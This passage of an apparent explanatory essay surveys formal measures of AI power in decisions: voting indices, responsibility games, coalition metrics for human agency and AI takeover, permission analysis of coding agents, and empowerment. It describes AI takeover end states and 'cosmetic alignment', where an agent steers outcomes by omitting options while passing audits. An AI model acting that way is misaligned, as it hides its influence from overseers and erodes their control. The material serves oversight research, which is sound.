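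In one of the paper's examples, a program tests a server by sending it requests. The system has four states. The program sends a request in "check", and the server answers correctly or incorrectly in "server". After a correct answer, the system enters "ok", where it can wait or test again. After an incorrect answer, it enters "fail" and tries again. The specification $GF\,\text{check} \wedge FG\,\neg\text{fail}$ requires that the system keeps testing forever and that the failures eventually stop.

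The adversary can violate this specification by always answering incorrectly if it controls "server", or by waiting forever if it controls "ok". The cooperative player therefore needs to control both states, and each has an importance of 1/2. The other two states have an importance of 0.

Mascle and colleagues then add a backup server, which "check" can choose instead of the original. The cooperative player still needs "ok", plus any two of "check", the server and the backup. If it controls both servers, it doesn't matter which one "check" picks. If it controls "check" and one server, it can always pick that server. The importance of "ok" stays at 1/2, while "check" and the two servers get 1/6 each. The backup makes the system much less dependent on the original server, but no less dependent on "ok". A measure based only on the smallest set of parts that makes a state decisive would give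 all four states 1/3 and miss this difference.

We can apply the same method to the veto rule by treating each day's decision as a separate part. If the specification is that the change never goes out, an adversary who controls any one day's decision can release the change if it is still waiting. The cooperative player therefore needs all three days, and each has an importance of 1/3. Under the delay rule, each day has an importance of 0 because the change goes out whatever anyone does. The values add up to 1 if the system can either meet or violate the specification, and to 0 if it is certain to do one or the other.

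The method can also handle actions with uncertain results. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for systems with random events, in which $v(C)$ is the highest probability the cooperative player can guarantee of meeting the specification. If a set of parts could otherwise guarantee that a change is released, a one-in-a-million chance of failure lowers $v(C)$ from 1 to 0.999999 instead of to 0. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also assigns responsibility to individual agents in settings with chance.

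Calculating importance exactly is hard, and how hard depends on the type of specification. Mascle and colleagues studied three questions.

| Specification | Can a given set of parts guarantee it? | Does a part have any importance? | How important is the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach a certain state, or keep returning to it** | Polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| **Any combination of "keeps returning to" conditions** | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
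| **Any formula of linear temporal logic** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

In the last two rows, the final column refers to deciding whether the importance exceeds a given threshold. The server specification is written in linear temporal logic, whose operators, such as $F$ and $G$, apply to a single run of the system. "NP-complete" means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. Here, an answer is a set $C$ for which adding the part lets the cooperative player win. "#P-complete" problems require counting all such answers, and 2EXPTIME problems can take doubly exponential time. Mascle and colleagues conclude that unrestricted formulas make practical use essentially impossible.

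### Before and after a failure

The importance value is forward-looking because it is based on everything a system could do. After an accident, investigators usually want a backward-looking measure based on what actually happened.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines forward and backward responsibility for games in which players may not know each other's moves. A coalition has forward responsibility for an event if it could prevent the event from the start, whatever the others do, and no smaller group within it could. It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point, it could have guaranteed that the event would not happen, given what it knew. It has causal backward responsibility if a different choice by the coalition would have prevented the event with everyone else's strategy held fixed.

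The paper illustrates this with a coin game in which the event to avoid is a mismatch. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, a coin toss replaces player 2's choice, and player 3 sees the result before choosing. No player can guarantee a match alone from the start, but player 3 can do so together with either of the others. Suppose player 1 chose mode B and the sides did not match. Player 3 saw the toss and could have matched it, so player 3 alone has strategic backward responsibility.

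The authors prove a link between the forward and strategic backward definitions that holds if players remember their own past moves and observations. A coalition can prevent an event from the start if and only if, for every way the event could come about, some group within the coalition has strategic backward responsibility.

Under the majority rule, suppose the AI and one reviewer voted for a release and the other reviewer voted against it. The AI has causal responsibility, because the release would have been blocked if it had voted against it. The AI alone does not have strategic responsibility, because it voted without knowing how the reviewers would vote. Dividing causal responsibility with the Shapley value gives 1/2 to the AI, 1/2 to the reviewer who agreed with it and nothing to the other reviewer. If all three had voted for the release, any two of them could have blocked it by voting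 against it, and each would get 1/3.

Investigators must also decide what to assume about choices that nobody had to make. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a railway with three switches. The first sends a train to the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. In the accident, the train went through the first and second switches and onto the unfinished line. Nobody knows what the third switch would have done. The optimistic version assumes it would have helped prevent the accident, and the pessimistic version assumes it would not have. The Shapley values are as follows.

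| | First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Backward, optimistic** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Backward, pessimistic** | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The forward values match those of the majority rule, because any two switches can guarantee a safe arrival. In the optimistic version, the first switch could have prevented the accident alone by sending the train to the third switch. In the pessimistic version, this would have worked only if the third switch also cooperated.

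The optimistic version is much easier to calculate. For specifications that rule out certain bad states, it takes polynomial time, while the pessimistic version is #P-complete. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends both versions to other specifications and gives an algorithm that starts with a coarse grouping of states and refines it. In large models with few responsible states, this sped up the search for those states by several orders of magnitude. The paper also uses the algorithm to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

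### From states to actors

A model of a real program can have hundreds of thousands of states, and a responsibility value for each would be hard to interpret. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) group states into "actors" before calculating the values. An actor can be a module of the program, all the states in which a variable has a certain value, or an action. The calculation time grows exponentially with the number of actors but only linearly with the number of states, so large models are manageable if their states are grouped into few actors. In their tests, the method handled 500,000 states divided among seven actors.

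Grouping states by time can show when decisions matter. In one example, Ada is driving from Malmö to Västerås but doesn't know the way. Rebeca does, but she needs sleep. They leave at 8:00 and want to arrive by 20:00. Grouping the states by hour gives positive responsibility only to 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00, so Rebeca can sleep the rest of the time. The same calculation could show when a human supervisor has to watch an automated system, if the model includes every route to failure.

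The pessimistic assumption can matter a lot. In another example, Rebeca installs ordinary glass in a window instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks it with a rock. Julia could also have thrown a rock, but did not. Rebeca gets 2/3 of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia get 1/6 each. Julia gets as much as Ada because the method assumes that Julia would have broken the window if Ada had not. This is a strange way to assign blame, though it may be reasonable for finding weak points in a design.

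The results also depend on how the model is written. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in which philosophers compete for shared forks, the original model gave all the responsibility to the scheduler, the component that decides what happens next, because choosing which philosopher acted also determined which fork they took. When the researchers let each philosopher choose a fork first and announce the choice afterwards, half of the responsibility moved from the scheduler to the other modules. In a model of three generals, a similar change cut the scheduler's share from 100% to 8%. An AI agent's measured share could likewise depend on whether the model assigns a choice to the agent or to the software that coordinates it.

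Sometimes a surprising value exposes this problem. In a model of a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel, the sender's "waiting for acknowledgement" state got 2/3 of the responsibility for a failed transmission, even though the sender had no choice to make in that state. Regrouping the states by the positions of both the sender and the channel showed that the choices responsible for the failure were the channel's, since it could lose the message.

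### Rules and people

The main objection to the voting indices is that they ignore what voters want, how they usually vote and whether they tend to vote alike. Under the majority rule, the AI is pivotal only when the two reviewers disagree. If each reviewer independently approves 90% of changes, they disagree on 18% of them. If the reviewers have similar training and disagree on only 5% of changes, the AI's vote decides 5% of releases, far below the 50% or 33% that the indices give.

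The usual reply is that the indices measure the rules, not the people. Reviewers leave and their habits change, but the voting rule stays the same until someone rewrites it. The designer of a release process may not know who the reviewers will be.

This reply fully works only at the extremes. Luxembourg would have scored zero however anyone voted, because no pattern of votes made it pivotal. A voter who is pivotal in every pattern scores 1 whatever the others do. The order of the scores is also fairly robust, since a country with more votes can never score lower than one with fewer on either index. But a value such as 1/2 depends on both the voting rule and an assumption about the voters, which is why the two indices disagree about the AI. The indices are useful for comparing voting rules, but voting records are better evidence of how often an AI's vote has mattered.

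Voting records can also understate the AI's control. Suppose the AI recommends a vote on each change, and both reviewers always follow its recommendation. The reviewers never disagree, so the AI's own vote is never pivotal, yet its recommendation determines every release. Changing the probabilities in the index would not correct this, because the index holds the reviewers' votes fixed when the AI changes its own. Measuring the AI's control here requires a model of how the reviewers respond to its recommendations, which depends on the people as well as the rules.

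## Who holds decisive power once AI systems take part in decisions?

In 2026, several research groups began using coalitions to measure how much power AI systems hold alongside people. They asked which coalitions of humans and AI systems can bring about a result, and how those coalitions change as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Counting the humans in decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND proposed three metrics for tracking how much people can still decide together. The metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, and the size and composition of the minimal ones. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Under the majority rule, the minimal decisive coalitions are the three possible pairs of voters, and the AI belongs to two of them.

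Moon and Boudreaux also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- human disenfranchisement, where fewer humans have a role in the decision;
- AI enfranchisement, where AI systems gain decision-making power of their own;
- agenda control, where AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide.

A small hypothetical committee that decides by majority vote illustrates the first two. It starts with three humans. Its owner adds two AI systems one at a time, then removes two of the humans. "Decisive" here means able to settle the vote either way.

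| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All-human ones | All-AI ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 humans** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **3 humans, 1 AI** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **3 humans, 2 AIs** | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **2 humans, 2 AIs** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 human, 2 AIs** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last committees each have three minimal coalitions of two members, so they can't be distinguished by the number and size of their coalitions. Only the composition of the coalitions shows that the humans decide everything in the first committee and can decide nothing without an AI in the last. The humans lose most of their all-human coalitions when the first AI joins, because they must then all agree to get their way without it.

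Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would protect people's power to block decisions, but not their power to act without the AIs' agreement. In the committee of two humans and two AIs, for example, every decisive coalition contains a human, so the AIs cannot release anything alone, but neither can the humans. To protect people's power to act, a rule would have to require that at least one decisive coalition be all human.

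### One coalition that decides everything

The model also has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux offer this state as a reference point for monitoring how far human agency has eroded.

This condition resembles a much older result. In social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, a coalition is decisive for option $x$ over option $y$ if the group ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever every member of the coalition does. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of finitely many voters, over three or more options, into a group ranking. It assumes that the rule

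1. gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are;
2. follows any unanimous preference;
3. ranks two options using only the voters' rankings of those two.

Arrow proved that any such rule has a dictator. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, studies Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann's later explanation of this result in terms of coalitions. Under Arrow's conditions, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves one minimal coalition, as in the end state. Either a coalition or its complement is always decisive, which shrinks the minimal coalition to one person.

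Arrow's theorem limits which voting rules are possible, but it doesn't show whether adopting AI leads towards the end state. Real committees avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. Majority voting gives up the first condition, because it sometimes produces no consistent ranking.

The end state can also be harmless, at least if we read the condition literally. If a release needs the approval of all three humans on a committee, the only coalition that can both release and block is the whole committee, so the single minimal coalition includes everyone. The end state is alarming only if we also know that the coalition is small or contains no humans. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes the end state as the AIs being in control.

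Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to reverse a transfer of power to AI systems. The AIs would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These reasons seem plausible, but they concern AI behaviour, human skills and institutions, which a list of coalitions does not describe. Two organisations with identical coalitions could differ greatly in how easily they could return to human decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing this separately, by checking whether an organisation still has the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

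Boudreaux also suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI handles. Override rates are evidence about exercised control, which the coalition metrics don't measure. But they are hard to interpret, because a falling rate could mean either that reviewers have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how new models affect human decision-making.

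### Authority in coding agents

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured coalitions in software that people already use: coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and operate other applications. Such an agent often works alongside a user who approves its requests, a second AI model that reviews them, or further agents that it starts. *AuthorityLens* calls each of these participants a "principal".

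The method starts with a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. The next step is to look for each outcome's minimal sufficient coalitions, which are sets of principals that can bring it about on their own but could not if any one member dropped out.

Their example is a bank that wants to compensate a client. In the first version, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay. In the second, the handler can pay directly and is a sufficient coalition on their own. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve it, so the only minimal coalition contains both.

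The paper summarises these coalitions with three measures. Suppose the list has $n$ outcomes and the system can achieve $k$ of them. Let $m(x)$ be the size of the smallest sufficient coalition for outcome $x$, and $d(p,x)$ the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal $p$. Then

$$\text{System Authority} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{Authority Separation} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\text{achievable } x} m(x),$$

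$$\text{Principal Authority of } p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{all } x} \frac{1}{d(p,x)} .$$

System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can achieve. Authority Separation is the average number of principals who must act together. Principal Authority gives a principal 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. In the bank, System Authority rises from the first version to the second, and Authority Separation rises from the second to the third.

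Principal Authority can differ between two decision rules even when the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are the same for both. Suppose the AI and one reviewer decide whether to release a change. The AI scores 1/2 on both indices, whether a release needs one approval or two. Its Principal Authority for the outcome "released" is 1 if either can release the change alone and 1/2 if both must approve.

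Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of the coding agents OpenAI Codex, Google Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They inspected the source code and ran experiments in simulated environments, using a list of 599 outcomes. The table shows nine of the configurations. The column for outcomes that need a human follows from the paper's description of each configuration.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Outcomes that need a human | Authority Separation | Main assistant's Principal Authority |
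|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Codex, Ask for approval** | 597 | 279 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| **Codex, Approve for me** | 597 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| **Codex, Full Access** | 599 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **OpenCode, Build and Plan (each)** | 537 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| **Gemini CLI, Default** | 552 | 473 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| **Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review** | 552 | 473 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| **Gemini CLI, Yolo** | 552 | 7 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
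| **Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review** | 552 | 7 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 achievable in the other two modes. It mainly changes who has to take part. The assistant can achieve all of the outcomes alone under Full Access, compared with 53% in the other modes.

OpenCode's mode names are misleading in a different way. Plan mode is meant mainly for planning and restricts how the agent edits files, but it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, each with a single principal. Gemini CLI's planning mode does reduce the achievable outcomes, from 552 to 76.

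In the first two rows, "Ask for approval" sends 279 outcomes to a human, and "Approve for me" sends the same 279 to an AI reviewer. I expect most users to care about this difference, but the paper's system-level measures don't show it, because both modes have the same System Authority and Authority Separation. To see that an AI has replaced the human, we have to look at who is in the coalitions, which is Moon and Boudreaux's third metric.

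### More agents, more checks?

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects, which Chen and colleagues call replication and separation. Under replication, the new agent can do what an existing agent could already do alone. Codex's assistant can start other assistants that inherit its permissions and have the same score. In OpenCode, even a helper agent meant for exploring code can achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Under separation, the new agent has to take part before anything happens. Model Review in Gemini CLI works this way, and it lowers the assistant's score in Yolo mode from 0.916 to 0.468.

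Principal Authority is a less reliable guide to a human's power to refuse. When Gemini CLI's Default mode gains an AI reviewer, the user's score falls from 0.395 to 0.263 because each outcome that needs the user's approval now requires three approvals instead of two. The user can still block the same 473 outcomes as before.

The measure also leaves out some ways of stopping an agent. It counts a coalition as sufficient if its members can bring about an outcome without help, even if someone else could have interfered. It doesn't count a user's ability to switch off the agent unless the list of outcomes includes "the agent stops". An effectivity function would count that ability.

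Chen and colleagues describe some of their figures as bounds because they may have missed ways of achieving an outcome. Finding another way could only add achievable outcomes or reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, so System Authority is a lower bound and the required participation for each outcome is an upper bound. Principal Authority is neither, because a new way could raise one principal's score or lower a reviewer's by making that reviewer unnecessary. Average separation could also rise or fall. For example, a newly found outcome that needs three principals would raise it.

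The figures also describe what is possible in particular versions of the software, without measuring how likely or harmful it is. Each of the 599 outcomes has equal weight, so the two that Full Access adds have little effect on the figures even if they are the worst two. Each reviewer also counts as a full participant, however careless it is. Chen and colleagues note that human approvers accept most permission prompts, so an Authority Separation of 2 may involve much less checking than readers would expect.

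### Power in a workflow

Agents contribute by doing the work as well as by giving approval, and an agent that performs a necessary task can hold up everything after it. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues measure this power using Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move the process along. When a transition fires, it removes tokens from the places before it and adds tokens to the places after it. Each transition has a list of agents who can perform it.

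The authors start with "atomic power", the power that comes with a single action. It has four conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** performing the action brings about the outcome.
- **Usability:** the agent is in a position to perform it.
- **Opportunity:** the outcome has not already happened.
- **Counterfactuality:** the outcome does not happen without the action.

On day 3 under the veto rule, an AI that is still holding the change has this power over its release. Under the delay rule it does not, because the change goes out on day 3 anyway, so the fourth condition fails. Marino and colleagues also allow for degrees of power. An action can succeed with some probability, and its "strength" is how much of the outcome it produces.

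For whole workflows, they compare four measures. Two depend on the shape of the process:

- The Usability index measures how large a share of the steps an agent can perform, averaged over the possible sequences of steps. If several agents can perform a step, they split the credit equally.
- The Gatekeeper index measures how many later steps depend directly on a step the agent can perform. A step counts if every route to it passes through the agent's step, with no other such bottleneck in between. Agents who can perform the same step again split the credit.

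The other two are the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices. Here, a coalition counts as winning if its members can complete the whole process between them.

One case has three agents and a process with four steps: a fork, branches A and B, and a join. Both branches must be finished before the join. All three agents can perform the fork and the join, but only agents 1 and 2 can perform branch A, and only agent 3 can perform branch B. For example, branch A could be writing the documentation for a release, which either of two engineers can do, and branch B could be running the security tests, which only an AI can do.

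A coalition can complete this process if it contains agent 3 and at least one of the others. Agent 3 is pivotal in a random ordering unless it comes first, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3. For the Banzhaf index, agent 3 is pivotal when it joins agent 1, agent 2 or both, and each of the others is pivotal only when it joins agent 3 alone. The paper rescales these counts of 3, 1 and 1 so that they add up to 1.

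| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usability** | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.403 |
| **Gatekeeper** | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Shapley–Shubik** | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| **Banzhaf (rescaled)** | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

The Gatekeeper index does not reflect agent 3's special position at all. Both branches and the join depend directly on the fork, so the fork gets all the credit, and any agent can perform it. The index also gives no credit to the last step of a process, because nothing comes after it. This is a serious weakness for studying oversight, because a person often gives final approval at the last step.

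The voting indices do find the bottleneck, but they take much longer to calculate. In tests with 6 to 20 agents, the calculation time grew exponentially for the voting indices and barely grew for the other two. The paper therefore concludes that the voting indices are unsuitable for most real organisations. Its model also assumes that agents act whenever they can, so an AI's power to refuse a task appears only indirectly, through the coalitions that cannot finish the task without the AI.

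### Deciding without a vote

Agenda control, the third route in Moon and Boudreaux's model, can give an AI power even if it never votes or approves anything. According to RAND, the humans may not know about the options the AI leaves out.

*Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, calls this "selection power". The term covers shaping which options exist, controlling which ones people see, and framing them through order or explanation. Formally, a selection function picks which subset $S$ of the admissible options $Y$ reaches the decision-maker. An agent has selection power when it alone controls this function.

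In an invented variation on the release example, three human reviewers decide by majority vote whether a change goes out on day 1, on day 3 or never. The AI has no vote, but it chooses which two of the three options they vote on. Each reviewer votes for the option they prefer, and the AI knows their preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1** | Day 1 | Day 3 | Never |
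| **Reviewer 2** | Day 3 | Never | Day 1 |
| **Reviewer 3** | Never | Day 1 | Day 3 |

If the AI offers day 1 and day 3, reviewers 1 and 3 choose day 1. If it offers day 3 and never, reviewers 1 and 2 choose day 3. If it offers never and day 1, reviewers 2 and 3 choose never. The AI can therefore get a majority of the human reviewers to vote for any of the three results by choosing which two to offer.

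These preferences form a cycle, which makes the AI unusually powerful. But whatever the reviewers prefer, the AI can choose between at least two results. If one option would beat both of the others, the AI can include it and let it win, or leave it out and get whichever of the other two would win.

Requiring the AI to show every option would only sometimes help. Suppose the reviewers vote on two options first, then vote between the winner and the third. With the preferences in the table, the option that enters last always wins, so an AI that sets the order still chooses the result. If one option would beat both others, it wins in any order, and the AI no longer controls the result.

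An index calculated from the reviewers' voting rule misses all of this, because it gives the AI a score of zero for having no vote and doesn't take into account who made the proposal.

We can include the AI by treating "offers the option" as a necessary step. Each option then needs the AI and two of the three reviewers. The AI's Shapley–Shubik index rises to 1/2, and each reviewer's is 1/6. AuthorityLens would count the AI as one of three necessary participants and give it 1/3, the same as each reviewer. These figures are better than zero, but each is calculated for a single option, so they miss the AI's ability to choose between options. An effectivity function for the enlarged game shows that the AI can rule out any one option but cannot force any. This is correct if the reviewers might vote in any way, but it understates the AI's control when their preferences are known.

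Selection power is hard to detect by checking what an AI proposes. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use the term "cosmetic alignment" for a system whose proposals all follow the rules but whose omissions steer results away from what its owners intended. An auditor who reads only the options in $S$ would find nothing wrong, because noticing the omissions requires knowing what else was in $Y$.

Their proposed architecture therefore generates candidate options outside the agent and uses a separate, rule-bound component to narrow them down. It also treats taking no action as a possible result. They tested it in simulated financial decisions with an agent that tried to exploit the selection process. They report that it stopped the agent from guaranteeing a particular result, although some options were still chosen disproportionately often. The tests assume that the agent cannot manipulate the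 person who makes the final decision. This leaves a gap because their definition of selection power includes framing, which is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

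## How many different outcomes can the agent's actions select between?

An AI that can choose between four outcomes seems to have more control than one that can choose between two. If a given action always led to the same outcome, we could count the outcomes. Usually chance and other people also affect the result, so an action makes some outcomes more likely without determining which one occurs. Empowerment extends the count to such cases by measuring the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states.

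Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted an aim for animals and robots that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where players tend to do better when they have more moves available. They summed up the advice to maximise empowerment as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

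### From entropy to capacity

Let $A$ be the agent's choice and $O$ the outcome. The entropy $H(O)$ measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know what the agent chose. The conditional entropy $H(O \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once they find out. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A) = \sum_{a,o} p(a)\,p(o \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)} .$$

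A lottery draw has high entropy, but its mutual information with the purchase of a ticket is zero.

Under the veto rule, if the AI picks each of its four options with probability 1/4, the outcome has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the AI's choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the choice and the outcome is 2 bits. An AI that flips a coin each day favours early releases, so its mutual information is 1.75 bits. An AI that always passes the change on day 1 has a mutual information of zero, because the outcome never varies.

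All three AIs have the same options, so a measure of potential control should give them the same score. Channel capacity does this by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution over actions could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O) .$$

Empowerment is this capacity. Under the veto rule it is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits for all three AIs, since no distribution over four outcomes has a higher entropy. Empowerment depends only on $p(o \mid a)$, which describes what each action would lead to, and not on how often the agent takes each action.

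The distribution that reaches the maximum is used only for the calculation. An AI that reviews software, for example, would do its job badly if it released software at random. Even an agent that seeks empowerment would not normally act according to this distribution, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in their survey *Empowerment* (2013).

Under the majority rule, suppose each reviewer independently votes for the change with probability 1/2. The change then goes out with probability 3/4 if the AI votes for it and 1/4 if the AI votes against it. The mutual information is highest when the AI votes each way half the time. The outcome then has an entropy of 1 bit, of which $H(1/4) \approx 0.81$ bits remain once we know the AI's vote, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event that happens with probability $p$. The AI's empowerment is therefore $1 - H(1/4)$, or about 0.19 bits.

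*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that capacity is the highest rate at which one can reliably send messages over a noisy channel, so this result doesn't mean that the AI has 19% of the control. If the AI used its decisions to signal to an outsider who sees only what happens to each change, it could send 2 bits per change under the veto rule. Under the majority rule, it would need more than five changes, on average, to send one bit.

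The AI's empowerment depends heavily on how the reviewers vote. If they always split, it is 1 bit. If each independently approves 90% of changes, it falls to about 0.08 bits, because the AI's vote seldom changes the outcome. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* similarly reports that moving agents lose empowerment when they interact with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, so agents that maximise empowerment avoid collisions.

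The AI's empowerment also depends on when we calculate it. Once the reviewers have voted, it is 1 bit if they split and zero if they agree. If the reviewers vote by flipping coins, the average is 1/2 bit. This equals the AI's Banzhaf index because the AI has 1 bit of empowerment exactly when it is pivotal.

### Fixed plans and reactions

The original definition covers a sequence of $n$ actions:

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n}) ,$$

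where $A_t^n$ is the sequence that starts at time $t$ and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register $n$ steps later. The agent commits to the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to anything that happens along the way. This is called open-loop empowerment. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, compare these sequences to scripts and argue that they can understate an agent's control. On a windy bridge, for example, an agent that can correct its course has much more control over where it ends up than one that follows a fixed list of steps.

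In a hypothetical variation on the release example, a screen shows a random digit, 0 or 1, and the AI then has to enter a digit. The change is released if the two match and blocked if they don't. An AI that fixes its digit in advance gets a release half the time whichever digit it picks, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An AI that reads the screen first can choose whether to release or block the change, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

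Once agents can react to what they observe, however, ordinary mutual information no longer measures their influence, because it is symmetric and so also counts the influence of observations on actions. Suppose the AI always copies the digit on the screen. The mutual information between its actions and everything it observes is 1 bit, even though the AI does not affect the digit and the change always goes out.

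Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this problem by adding up the information step by step:

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t} ; O_t \mid O_{1:t-1}) .$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave. For the AI that copies the digit, every term is zero, because its actions don't affect the digit, and the digit is enough to predict that the AI will copy it and release the change. If the AI instead reads the digit and flips a coin to decide whether to match it, the directed information is 1 bit.

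Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the ways the agent could react. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy in 2011 redefined empowerment using directed information. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment. When nothing is random, closed-loop empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable courses of events. The veto rule allows four such courses, so the AI's closed-loop empowerment is also 2 bits.

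We can also measure the flow in the other direction, from observations to actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) calls this an agent's plasticity. It proves that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and that there is a trade-off between an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment.

### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) tests whether empowerment can indicate an AI agent's general capability without a benchmark of hand-written goals. Earlier work by Myers and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect that it could. Under strong assumptions, including that rewards are spread uniformly at random over the possible states, an agent with more empowerment is guaranteed a higher minimum average reward.

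They did not measure capacity, however. Their "effective empowerment" is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[ I(a_t ; s_* \mid s_t) \big] ,$$

where $a_t$ is a single action that the agent takes under its own policy $\pi$, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. The average is over the states that the agent actually visits. There is no maximum over actions, so the result depends on the agent's habits.

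Under the veto rule, an AI that always passes the change on day 1 has an effective empowerment of zero, although its capacity is 2 bits. An AI that never passes a change also scores zero, even though it has blocked every release. Effective empowerment measures how much the variation in an agent's actions affects what happens next, so it doesn't fully measure exercised control either. To get enough variation, Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals.

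Their program, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from text logs in four steps:

1. Take an observation from a log, the action that followed it, and a later observation from the same run.
2. Use a pretrained language model and a small trainable network to convert these texts into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
3. Train networks to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. They do this once with only the current observation to go on, and once with the action as well.
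4. Average the difference between the two scores. The more the action helps to identify what came later, the higher the estimate.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games in which they could calculate the true empowerment by counting. One was a small grid with boxes, played by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, played by an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the states of each game, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. On the grid, empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes walled the agent in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes.

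They then reworded the observations, so that the same state could appear as many different sentences. Counting fails here because it treats each sentence as a new state. EELMA's typical error was only 0.048 bits on the grid and 0.127 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. But an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, against a true average of 0.295. That gap of 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, so the evidence that EELMA can handle rewording is stronger for the grid.

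Several changes to the agents and games affected the estimates:

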